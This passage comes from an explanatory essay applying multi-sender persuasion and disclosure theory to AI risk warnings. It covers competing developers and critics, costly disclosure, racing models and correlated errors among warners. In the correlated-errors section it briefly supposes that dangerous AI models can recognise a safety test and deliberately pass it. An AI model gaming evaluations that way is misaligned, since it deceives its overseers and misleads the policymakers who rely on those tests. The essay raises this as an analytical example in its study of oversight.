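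The condition holds, for example, when every sender can independently repeat a standard test as often as it likes, or when each can publish any selection from a common stock of facts. So if two AI companies could each run any number of tests on both companies' models, agreeing to coordinate what they publish could not give the public more information than rivalry would.

The condition can fail even when each sender could reveal everything. Suppose senders can run any number of tests except exactly one. If the others have run two, no single sender can bring the total to three, even though each could have run three alone. A sender who wants to reveal slightly more might then prefer to add nothing. The condition also fails when each sender can examine only its own product, and rivalry may then reduce what the public learns.

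Under Proposition 1, collusion can't produce a more informative outcome than competition, but many outcomes can't be ranked by informativeness. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, the receiver faces a major question and a minor one. Two senders with identical interests want her to get the major question right and stay undecided on the minor one. Acting together, they would reveal only the answer to the major question. Acting separately, they may both reveal only the answer to the minor one, because neither can withdraw what the other has published, and neither then gains by adding the answer to the major question. Neither outcome is more informative than the other, but the receiver would have preferred collusion. An AI policymaker could similarly learn how often a chatbot gives wrong answers but not whether it can hack a bank.

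The guarantee also holds only when senders don't pick their tests at random. If they do, a rival doesn't know how much information it needs to add.

### More senders and sharper disagreement

Competition can also increase when more senders join or when existing senders disagree more. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that neither change can make the least informative equilibrium less informative. These results require the matching condition and also require every sender to have access to the same tests.

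They focus on the least informative equilibrium because full revelation is an equilibrium whenever at least two senders can each reveal everything, even if none of them wants to. If one company publishes everything, nothing the other does makes any difference, so it may as well publish everything too. Two companies that both lean toward reassurance could in theory end up there, but only by failing to coordinate on the silence they both prefer. More generally, whenever one equilibrium is more informative than another, no sender prefers the more informative one, because a sender that did could have moved there alone. Focusing on the least informative equilibrium therefore avoids crediting competition with openness that all the senders would rather avoid.

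The table applies this to the policymaker with a prior of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. Each row gives the least informative equilibrium or, if there is only one sender, that sender's best choice.

| Senders | Her possible beliefs afterwards | She acts | Needless action | Missed danger | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm-leaning | 0 or 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Several alarm-leaning | 0 or 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
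| Several reassurance-leaning | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| One of each, secrecy weight 16 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| One of each, secrecy weight 6.25 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 12.5% | 1.25% | 8.75% | 10% |
| One of each, no shared interest | 0 or 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A second alarm-leaning sender adds nothing, because it has no reason to correct the first. A thousand signatures on a statement would not help the decision-maker either, if all the signatories wanted the same decision whatever the truth. She learns more from one opponent who can run the same tests than from any number of senders who lean the same way.

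Rivals with opposed interests on one question may share an interest in hiding the answer to another. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider two firms that can each advertise the quality of both firms' products. Both products may be bad, both may be good, or only the second firm's may be good. The customer always learns whether only the second firm's product is good, because the firms have opposed interests on that question. Otherwise, she may not learn whether both products are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to think they are good. Rival AI developers with access to each other's models might similarly tell customers which model is safer without telling them whether either is safe enough.

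### Rivals with separate studies

In the worked example, the reassurance-leaning sender aimed its follow-up at the models that had set off its rival's alarm. Opponents who commission separate studies at the same time cannot do that, and their studies do not satisfy the matching condition. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) shows that the receiver usually still learns the truth if the senders are fully opposed, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. With only two states, every equilibrium is fully revealing unless all the senders are indifferent to what the receiver learns.

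Either sender can publish a decisive study, after which the policymaker acts 20% of the time. Each can therefore guarantee itself at least its payoff from full revelation. The two payoffs always add up to the same total, so neither sender can get more than that in equilibrium. But a sender that leaves any doubt gives its rival a chance to get more.

Suppose the reassurance-leaning sender commissions a study that comes back clean for 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. Its rival can respond with a test that raises an alarm in every dangerous case and in one safe case in 36. The alarm alone raises the policymaker's belief that the model is dangerous to 0.9. If the other study comes back clean, her belief falls to 0.5, and she still acts. She therefore acts on every alarm, or 22.2% of the time, more than the 20% under full revelation. The reassurance-leaning sender would have done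 better with a decisive study. The same goes for any inconclusive study with a finite number of possible results, because one side or the other can always find a test strong enough to outweigh it.

With more than two states, the senders may withhold some information, but none that would change the decision. Ravindran and Cui give the example of an oil lobby and an environmental group that commission reports on whether climate change is a low, medium or high threat. A politician can pass no law, a weak one or a strong one. If she would choose a different option for each level of threat, she learns the level in every equilibrium. If she would pass the strong law for both a medium and a high threat, she may never learn which it is, but she still makes the right choice. An official choosing another expert to consult should therefore pick the one who disagrees most with her current experts.

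As the senders' interests approach full conflict, what they reveal approaches the whole truth. Opposed senders can also reveal the truth when they can't design their own tests. Ravindran and Cui consider a manufacturer's lobbyist and a consumer advocate who disagree about whether a politician should restrict a household chemical. Each can only choose how many people to test with one standard procedure. The politician generally learns the truth if neither faces a limit on that number and each could settle the question with enough tests. AI evaluators who share a standard attack test and can run it as often as they like would be in much the same position. But when senders must choose from a short, fixed list of tests, two opposed senders can reveal less than either would alone.

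Full information always helps a single policymaker, but it may not help a group that votes. In another of Ravindran and Cui's examples, three voters choose between two politicians, and the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first voter slightly prefers politician A in state 0 and strongly prefers politician B in state 1. The second voter has the same preferences with the states swapped, and the third always wants A. If they know nothing about the state, the first two both vote for B, who wins. If they know the state, one of the first two joins the third in voting for A, so A always wins, and the first two are worse off on average than if they had known nothing.

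### Advocates who search harder

We have assumed so far that tests take no effort, but finding evidence does. In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued that the need for effort strengthens the case for rivals. In their model, the decision-maker cannot see how hard her experts search, and she can make their pay depend only on what she decides. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, she does better with two opposed advocates than with one unbiased agent, because the advocates either find more evidence or cost her less in pay.

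Opposed warners have an advantage over a single neutral investigator because evidence of danger and evidence of safety can cancel out. Suppose a regulator tightens the rules on AI if she sees only evidence of danger, loosens them if she sees only evidence of safety, and otherwise leaves them alone. A search for either kind of evidence takes a month and succeeds 40% of the time. She hires one neutral investigator and pays a bonus whenever the rules change. One search earns the bonus 40% of the time, but two searches earn it only 48% of the time, because the rules don't change if both succeed. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the investigator won't do it unless the bonus is worth at least 12.5 months' pay. With that bonus, the regulator spends an average of six months' pay on two months' work.

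If she hires two advocates and pays each only when the rules move in that advocate's direction, an advocate who searches wins when that search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 months' pay is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the regulator spends two months' pay on average for the same two searches. Advocates who already care about the outcome should need a smaller bonus. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model to contracts that pay for information as well as for decisions, finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. AI companies and campaign groups already pay for their own investigations, so the public gets some of this work without hiring anyone.

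Hyun Song Shin's 1998 model compares a policymaker who hears two advocates, each with an independent piece of checkable evidence, with one who sees a single piece directly. The advocates always provide more information. For example, suppose a test is right 80% of the time, whether the AI model is dangerous or safe. If the prior probability of danger is 0.2, one result pointing to danger raises it to 0.5. If the policymaker acts on that result, she is wrong 20% of the time, the same as without the test. With two independent results, she acts only if both point to danger, and she is wrong 10.4% of the time.

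If she knows that each advocate has exactly one result, she can work out both results, since an advocate who shows nothing must have one that helps the other side. Two neutral investigators who reported everything would serve her equally well. The gain over one investigator therefore comes from the second test, and the advocates' bias does no harm as long as she knows that each has one result.

### Rivals who can only talk

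Much of the autumn's argument about AI was cheap talk, which the audience couldn't check. Opposition alone doesn't make such talk informative. If one sender always wants action, the other never does, and neither can show any evidence, their contest is the same whether the model is dangerous or safe. Any message that would persuade the policymaker to act if the model were dangerous would also work if it were safe, so she acts equally often in both cases.

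Senders can reveal more information when their preferred policies vary with the truth. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied two such experts who know the same facts about a single question and speak in turn. If both lean in the same direction, the policymaker gains nothing by consulting the second. If they lean in opposite directions, she always gains by hearing both. One round of advice still never gives her the whole truth, but letting the experts rebut each other can.

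Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when there is more than one question and at least two senders, full revelation is generally possible, however large the conflict of interest. The receiver relies on each sender only where that sender has no reason to mislead her.

Suppose a policymaker has to decide how strictly to test AI models and how much to spend on defending public networks against AI-assisted attacks. An AI company and a network security firm both know the right answer to each question. The company wants testing to be too lax but has no stake in the spending, while the security firm wants too much spending but has no stake in the testing. She can ask the company about spending and the security firm about testing, and both can tell the truth without hurting their own interests. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*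 (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a laboratory version with two senders and two yes-or-no questions, and receivers learned more from two senders than from one.

This works less well for an alarm-leaning and a reassurance-leaning sender who disagree only about testing. Both could be honest about spending, but neither would be a safe source on testing. For a standard form of preferences, the working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives a sufficient condition: the senders' ideal points are linearly independent. With two questions, this rules out biases that lie along the same line, including exactly opposite ones. For cheap talk, a policymaker therefore needs senders whose biases are different but not opposite. A company that wants lax testing and a critic who cares mainly about military contracts might together tell her more than the company and its fiercest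 opponent.

Both models also assume that the experts have the same information. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) finds that when each expert has only their own piece of the information, the receiver cannot learn the whole truth from cheap talk, no matter how many experts she hears from.

### What the argument requires of AI warners

The strongest results, in which rivals can run any test and the policymaker ends up making no mistakes, rest on assumptions that a real dispute about AI would have to meet at least roughly:

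- The senders choose their tests simultaneously. If they take turns, a sender may sit on a result it would like to publish because it expects a rival to respond with something worse. In September 2026, AI executives answered one another within hours.
- The policymaker sees every test and its result. Gentzkow and Kamenica relax this slightly. A sender may see its result first and decide what to show, provided that it can prove the result and that she knows which test it ran. A company that tests in secret does not qualify.
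- Tests are free. If they are expensive, two campaign groups that want the same evidence may each wait for the other to pay for it.
- No sender has private information when it chooses its test. Otherwise, the choice of test could itself be a clue. For fully opposed senders, Ravindran and Cui find that the truth still generally comes out if nobody's private information is close to conclusive. But a developer may have watched its model for months before an outsider sees it.
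- The policymaker takes in everything and updates correctly. No sender can then bury a rival's finding under a pile of useless ones. A legislator with one afternoon to read a dozen technical reports is not like that.
- Each sender can match what all of them could reveal together. An alarm-leaning critic would need to be able to test a company's unreleased model as thoroughly as the company can.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because a critic without access can dispute a published test but cannot run one the company left out.

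## The case that rivals reveal less when each holds its own evidence

When each rival holds evidence that nobody else can supply, competition may leave the public knowing less than if the rivals had agreed in private on what to publish.

### Two drug companies that stay silent

Gentzkow and Kamenica show this with two drug companies. For any patient, each drug has a 20% chance of working well, whether or not the other one does. Half of the patients always buy the drug that seems more likely to work, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working is above 50%. Each company can publish nothing or publish a test that shows every patient whether that company's drug will work for her. The companies decide at the same time, and each wants as many buyers as possible.

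The table gives the share of all patients who buy from the first company and from the second.

| | Second company silent | Second company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| First company silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| First company publishes | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If both companies stay silent, they split the undemanding half of the market, for a share of 0.25 each, and the demanding half buys nothing. If only the second company publishes, a fifth of all patients learn that its drug works for them and buy it. The undemanding patients who learn that it doesn't work for them switch to the first company's untested drug, since a 20% chance is better than none. They are 80% of half the market, so the first company's share is 0.40. If both publish, 36% of the demanding patients find a drug that works for them, which adds 0.09 to each company's share of 0.25.

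Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Its sales are 0.25 instead of 0.20 if the rival is silent, and 0.40 instead of 0.34 if the rival publishes. Both companies therefore stay silent, although each would sell more if both published. Patients are also worse off, because only 10% of them get a drug that works, compared with 36% if both companies publish. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would publish both tests.

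The result reverses if each company can also test the other's drug. A company that exposes its rival's drug raises its own share from 0.25 to 0.40 if the rival does nothing, and from 0.20 to 0.34 if the rival has already exposed the company's own drug. Each company therefore publishes the facts about the other's drug, and patients learn the facts about both.

### The same numbers applied to AI developers

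Gentzkow and Kamenica don't discuss AI, but their example applies to two developers that can each report hazards only in their own model. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being safe enough for a given customer's work. Half the customers, say start-ups, always buy the model that seems safer. The other half, say hospitals, buy only if a model is more likely than not to be safe for them. The payoffs are the same as before, so neither developer publishes its tests and the hospitals buy nothing. A developer that published alone would lose start-ups to a rival whose model might be just as hazardous.

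In this example, a law that forced both developers to publish would increase sales for both. They might sincerely ask for such a law while refusing to publish first. A larger share of demanding customers would also help. If hospitals made up more than five eighths of the market instead of half, each developer would sell more by publishing, whatever its rival did.

Developers have occasionally tested each other's products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's models. Such access would end the drug companies' silence, but each developer had agreed to it, and the models were already public. A developer that can keep its rivals away from an unreleased model can still stay silent about it, as the drug companies could.

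### Limited evidence, partial evidence and haste

A sender may want to tell the public everything but be unable to do so alone. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, one food company sells genetically modified products and a competitor sells only unmodified ones. Either can study whether modification is safe. Doubt about safety drives many customers away from the first company and brings a few to the second. The first company would settle the question alone if it could, and the public would learn the truth. But suppose each company can run at most 1,000 trials. The first runs all of its trials and the second runs none, so the public gets half the evidence that the two would have produced if they had colluded. The first company would pay the second to run more trials, but in the example they can't write such a contract. A developer of autonomous AI agents could face the same problem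 if its main competitor sold simpler chatbots and had skilled testers of its own, because the competitor would have no reason to help remove doubts about agents.

Silence can also persist when all the senders want the public to be fully informed. Suppose two senders can each reveal a different fact. Both want the public to know both facts, but would rather it knew neither than only one. For example, one AI company might know that models can exploit a flaw in banking software, while another knows how to repair it. Announcing the flaw alone would invite attacks, and publishing the repair alone would show attackers where to look. If each company expects the other to say nothing, both say nothing. They could solve this problem by agreeing to publish, because each wants to publish once it is sure that the other will. The drug companies, by contrast, would each gain by breaking such an agreement.

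Gentzkow and Kamenica also consider two newsrooms that must choose between a fast report and a thorough one. Good reporters finish thorough work sooner than bad ones, so the timing of a thorough report shows readers how good a newsroom's reporters are. Most newsrooms in the example have bad reporters. Unless the newsrooms care enough about accuracy, both rush out a report based on the same public information, although they would jointly prefer to be thorough. An embargo long enough for the slower reporters to finish removes the incentive to rush, but a newsroom with no interest in accuracy may still not bother to check. Similarly, a common publication date for evaluations of a new AI model could discourage testers from racing, but it would not make careless testers more careful.

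### How an extra warner can reduce information

The guarantee that an extra sender doesn't reduce information also assumes that senders can correlate their tests freely, that they choose them simultaneously and that they don't randomise. *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) gives examples in which adding a sender reduces information when any one of these assumptions fails.

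The example of the policymaker with a prior of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5 shows why correlation matters. A lone alarm-leaning group leaves her belief that there is danger at either 0 or 0.5, and she acts 40% of the time. Suppose she would also scrap some existing safety rules if her belief fell below 0.05. The first group cares only about getting the new restriction, but a second group cares equally about getting it and keeping the old rules. The second group therefore commissions a study that leaves her belief at 0.05 two thirds of the time and at 0.5 one third of the time.

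If the first group could run a follow-up test only in the cases where the policymaker's belief is left at 0.05, the test would move her belief to either 0 or 0.5, and she would again act 40% of the time. But if the group can only commission a separate study, whose results don't depend on what the other study found, that study will sometimes find no sign of danger in cases where she was already about to act. If it is strong enough to raise her belief from 0.05 to 0.5, she will act at most 24% of the time, compared with 33% if the first group stays silent. So the first group publishes nothing, and the policymaker never learns that the models are safe, whereas with only one group she would have learned this in 60% of cases.

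Randomising can also deprive the policymaker of information. Suppose two groups each hold a study that would settle her decision. Each wants her to see one study but not both, because the two together would help attackers copy the hazard. Each group gets a payoff of 1 if exactly one study is published, 0 if neither is and −1 if both are. A group on its own would always publish. If the two groups can't coordinate, they may settle into an equilibrium in which each publishes a third of the time. The policymaker then sees no study in four cases out of nine.

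### Speaking in turn

A small example shows how expecting a reply can keep a sender quiet. The policymaker again imposes a reporting duty once she puts the probability of danger at one third, and a ban once she puts it at two thirds. After an earlier study, she puts it at exactly one third. A company wants to avoid the duty, but a ban would cost it three times as much. A campaign group, which speaks after the company, values the ban one and a half times as much as the duty.

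The company could publish a test that leaves the policymaker's belief at 0.3 eight times out of nine and at 0.6 otherwise. If nobody replied, it would usually escape the duty. But the group would follow up in both cases. At 0.3 it would run a further test that usually raises her belief to one third, and at 0.6 it would run one that usually raises it to two thirds. She would then impose a ban about 9% of the time and nothing about 9% of the time. This would be worse for the company than staying silent, so it publishes nothing. The group is content with the duty and has no reason to publish either, so the policymaker learns nothing. If the two had to choose their tests simultaneously, the company would run its test without fearing a reply, so silence could not last and the only equilibrium would be full revelation.

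Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, prove that speaking in turn never produces a more informative equilibrium than speaking simultaneously, as long as senders can correlate their tests and don't randomise. With only two states, such as dangerous and safe, speaking in turn is always either less informative or equally informative. They exclude only the rare preferences that leave a sender exactly indifferent between different outcomes.

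They also find that how much the decision-maker learns depends on whether a new sender speaks before or after the original one. In one of their examples, the prior is 0.8, and the original sender acting alone would move her belief to either 0.5 or 1. If a new sender speaks afterwards, it will move any belief between 0 and two thirds to one of those two endpoints. The original sender doesn't want that, so it moves her belief to two thirds or 1 instead, and she learns less than she would have from the original sender alone. If the new sender speaks first, it reveals everything, because it knows that the original sender would turn any remaining uncertainty into the outcomes the new sender likes least.

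Adding a speaker who goes before everyone else can't make the outcome less informative. Later speakers will give more evidence whenever they gain by changing what the audience believes, so only some beliefs survive to the end. The new first speaker can't bring back a belief that later speakers would have removed, and may rule out others. A speaker added in the middle or at the end may make the outcome more or less informative. A legislature that wants to add a witness should therefore hear her first, though this advice assumes that each witness can present everything in one turn. Under that assumption, extra rounds of rebuttal add almost nothing. Li and Norman suggest that real hearings need them because witnesses know different things and can't explain a complex matter all at once.

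Taking turns does less harm when one sender's gain is always the other's loss. Wu (2018), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, finds that in this case there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver learns the whole truth.

### When publishing or hiding is costly

When tests cost money, adding warners who want the same evidence can make it less likely to appear, because each may be more tempted to let another pay. Suppose a study is worth 10 to each group and costs 6. A single group would pay for it. With two groups that can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each pays 40% of the time, so nobody pays 36% of the time. With ten groups, the chance that nobody pays rises to about 57%.

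Costs also change how companies respond to one another's disclosures. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study senders who may have evidence, which they can withhold but not forge, and who can't prove they have none. Each wants to push the receiver's belief as far as possible in one direction. If neither publishing nor hiding evidence costs anything, each sender discloses exactly what it would alone, though the receiver still gains from the second sender's evidence.

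This changes when publishing is costly because of legal review or the risk of lawsuits. Suppose an AI company's private test puts the chance of danger at 0.2, but the policymaker will assume 0.4 if she hears nothing. Publishing lowers her estimate by 0.2, so the company publishes if the cost is equivalent to 0.15 on the same scale.

Now suppose a rival will publish an independent test that is right 80% of the time. The company thinks its model is probably safe, so it expects the test to reassure the policymaker, lowering her estimate from 0.4 to about 0.33 on average even if the company says nothing. Publishing its own evidence would now gain the company only 0.13, which is too little to justify the expense, so it doesn't publish. When disclosure is costly, a sender has less reason to disclose if another sender does. The receiver may therefore end up worse off with two senders than with one,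 even if the senders' interests are opposed.

The effect reverses if companies are penalized for hiding evidence. In 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Suppose a company's test puts the chance of danger at 0.4, while silence would leave the policymaker's estimate at 0.2. Hiding the result keeps her estimate 0.2 lower, which outweighs an expected penalty equivalent to 0.15, so the company hides it. But if its rival will publish a test, the company expects her estimate to rise to about 0.25 even if it stays silent. The gain from hiding then falls just below the penalty, and the company discloses. With such penalties, each sender is more willing to disclose when others do, and an additional sender always helps the receiver.

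The two numerical cases rest on the same theorem. If a person knows more than the receiver, they expect any further evidence to move the receiver, on average, towards their own belief. Evidence from others therefore reduces what that person gains both by correcting the receiver's mistaken fear and by preserving the receiver's mistaken confidence.

For AI, this favours penalties for hiding hazards over relying on less burdensome disclosure alone. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without legal protection, organisations might have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. They suggested safe harbours, which shield those who report from liability. By reducing the burden of disclosure, these should make a single company more open. With several companies, however, Kartik and colleagues show that reducing this burden can leave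 the receiver worse off, because each company may rely more on the others to disclose.

Company filings give a rough idea of how disclosure spreads in practice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares them with records of 1,901 AI incidents. The share of companies and other AI actors whose filings disclosed any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. They rarely seemed to be responding to their own incidents. Of the 972 times one of them began disclosing a type of risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type in which it was involved. Disclosure of many risks rose together after the release of ChatGPT. This could mean that disclosure by some companies encourages others to disclose, but a shared shock would have the same effect. At most 2% of these actors disclosed risks from disinformation and surveillance or from the concentration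 of power.

### Why more rivals may end the silence

Optimists about competition can reply that the drug companies' silence depends on having two companies with only two choices each. If the first company could publish a weaker test that rules its drug out for 4% of patients, the chance that the drug works for the others would rise from 20% to almost 21%. All the undemanding patients among them would prefer it to the rival's untested drug, and the company's market share would rise from 25% to 48%. The rival could respond with a slightly stronger test. So silence is not an equilibrium when companies can release a little information at a time.

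Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, analyse a contest in which similar senders each disclose information about the quality of their own proposal, and a receiver chooses among the proposals. The contest has exactly one symmetric equilibrium. In it, each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, and discloses everything in the limit of infinitely many senders. No sender needs access to a rival's proposal for this to happen.

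More companies publish when there are more competitors, even if each drug company must publish everything or nothing. If three companies all stayed silent, each would have a sixth of the market, and one of them could raise its share to a fifth by publishing. In equilibrium, one of the three publishes, while in a market of four companies, three publish.

This reply works best when customers are choosing among AI models, because a developer that shows its model is safer can win business from the rest. It works less well when a government is deciding whether to restrict them all. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes settings where each sender has its own private state, as in Au and Kawai's contest, from settings where all the senders know about a common one. Whether AI in general is becoming dangerous concerns a common state. If one developer's alarming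 result would lead to restrictions on every developer, none of them can win by revealing it. Also, only a handful of developers make the most capable models, which is far from the limit of many competitors in which everyone discloses everything.

### Models of AI developers' own warnings

Economists have recently begun to model AI developers' disclosures. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders repair the affected systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Competitors also learned from the warning that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding such flaws, though Ding notes that public records can't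 show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

In Ding's model, a developer privately knows whether its tests have found a hazard, how advanced its research is, and what it would cost to validate and publish the finding. Hazards turn up more often in advanced projects. A published warning proves that the hazard exists but doesn't reveal how advanced the developer is. Defenders respond by making an accident less likely. A rival then decides whether to keep to its schedule or accelerate, and accelerating makes an accident more likely. The proven hazard gives the rival a reason to be cautious, but the rival also has a reason to hurry because it suspects that it is falling behind.

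An advanced developer has the most to lose if its rival accelerates, so it stays silent about hazards more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of the developers that find a hazard are advanced, and the rival accelerates if it thinks the warner is more than 60% likely to be advanced. If every developer published the hazards it found, the rival would always accelerate. Instead, enough advanced developers stay silent to bring their share of the published warnings down to 60%. The rival is then indifferent and accelerates only some of the time. A regulator who depends on voluntary warnings would therefore hear too little from the projects where hazards are most common.

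Rewards for reporting lead to more warnings but also more racing. The table gives Ding's results for a small reward, a larger reward, and the small reward combined with a confidential channel that informs defenders but not the rival. This channel reaches fewer defenders than a public warning does.

| | Smaller reward | Larger reward | Smaller reward and confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that report a hazard they have found | 18% | 33% | 31% |
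| Other developers that report a hazard they have found | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The changes are small compared with the 3.6% accident risk assumed in the illustration when nobody can warn, and their size depends on invented numbers, so their direction is more informative. With the larger reward, warnings do more harm than good because the rival always accelerates. With the confidential channel, advanced developers can warn defenders without alerting the rival, and both kinds of developer report more hazards than they do for the same reward without the channel.

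Ding also identifies a case in which voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident. If a developer gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when the help to defenders outweighs the danger of provoking its rival. Publicity and other outside rewards remove this guarantee, because the developer may then warn even when doing so does more harm than good. If warnings help a company attract investors, this may therefore lead it to issue harmful warnings, as well as affecting its credibility.

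AI may also be changing how much a warning helps defenders. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), telling the public about a software flaw used to affect when attackers learned of it. As AI makes searching for flaws almost effortless, attackers find them whether or not anyone announces them. Defenders then have a head start only while they have access to a newer model than attackers do. This weakens one argument for secrecy, because a developer can't protect the public merely by keeping quiet.

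Journalists and other commentators could supply some of the information that developers withhold. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates populations of self-interested developers and users, in which media coverage damages the reputation of developers that neglect safety. Coverage can lead developers to make safe products, but it fails if it isn't reliable enough, or if following the media or making products safe costs too much. Reporters who can't see a company's tests will struggle to be reliable enough.

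In other models, openness slows a race when it applies to every developer at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the hazard their speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs complete a period of very rapid progress in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of resources spent on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without such a limit, because none could get ahead. Safety audits alone don't slow them, since each lab still gains as much from speed. In Ding's model, by contrast, one developer gives away a hint of its progress while its rival reveals nothing.

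*Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers two firms that can each see, perfectly and immediately, whether the other has stopped developing its technology. At some level of capability, a firm would prefer to stop even if its rival never advanced again. If one firm stops there, the other will too, so neither has a reason to go further. The proof depends on each firm seeing the other's decision this clearly, which a public promise to slow down doesn't make possible.

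## The case that many warners repeat one error

Even if every developer, researcher and critic published all they knew about the danger of AI, they could mislead the public by making the same mistake. When a thousand people read one flawed study and honestly report its conclusion, they add no evidence beyond the study itself. Nobody has hidden anything, so better disclosure rules would not solve the problem.

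### Shared interests and shared errors

People who say AI warners all have the same bias may mean that the warners have a shared interest or that their errors are correlated.

Warners with a *shared interest* want the same decision, so they have no reason to correct one another. This is why the policymaker learned nothing from a second sender who also leaned toward alarm.

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several sources make together because they share data, methods, training or incentives. Even honest sources and opponents can make them. Suppose an AI company and its critic both rely on a test that dangerous models can recognise and deliberately pass. Both will find such models safe. The critic wants to prove the company wrong, but repeating the test won't help. A policymaker needs somebody with a different test, whatever that person's motives.

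### What dependent sources are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much such sources can add. In the simplest case, *n* sources estimate the same quantity, such as the damage a model could do. Each estimate is the truth plus an error with variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error adds up *n* terms for the separate errors and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs:

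*σ*²[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*² = *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*

The average of *m* independent sources would have an error variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the *n* dependent ones are worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
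| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than two. In general, the limit is 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) rewrites the formula as 1/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), which makes it easier to see why there is a limit. Each source's error has a shared part, with variance *rσ*², and a private part, with variance (1 − *r*)*σ*². Averaging more sources shrinks the private part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for experts who state probabilities.

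A constant bias is worse still. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 5% and every warner's estimate is, on average, ten percentage points too high. One warner might give 12% and another 19%, but a thousand of them will average about 15%. Averaging so many estimates removes the scatter and makes the wrong figure look precise. Anyone who knew the size of the bias could subtract it, but comparing the warners' estimates with one another won't reveal it.

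The formula also assumes that the audience sees only the sources' conclusions. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. In a simple case, ten experts each average the results of ten equally good studies, five that all of them have read and five that nobody else has. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, so their ten opinions carry only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. But together they have read 55 studies, 5.5 times as many as one expert has. If they publish the studies as well as their opinions, the audience can count each study once and recover the lost information. The audience can't do this with a joint statement signed by many experts.

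### Why the freedom to correlate helps

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's theory, rivalry works best when senders can correlate their tests with one another's. This seems paradoxical, because the audience learns less when the senders' errors are correlated.

In the persuasion theory, a sender chooses how its test correlates with a rival's. If it can see where the rival's test might mislead, it can aim a follow-up at those cases, as the reassurance-leaning sender did with the models that had set off the alarm. It can therefore avoid repeating the rival's mistakes. Senders make correlated errors when they can't do this because every available test has the same weakness.

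With two independent tests that are each right 80% of the time, the policymaker is wrong 10.4% of the time. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 15.2%. If the two tests always fail together, it rises to 20%, and the second test adds nothing. If the second tester could design a test that never failed on the same model as the first, the policymaker would be wrong only 8% of the time.

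Competition between opposed warners may reveal the results of the best available tests, but it can't correct an error shared by every test that either of them could run.

### Measuring the overlap among AI judges

Measuring correlated errors requires many questions with known answers, which are available for AI models that grade other models' work but not for warnings about catastrophe. Researchers now routinely use such models as judges, often in panels, assuming that different models will make different mistakes.

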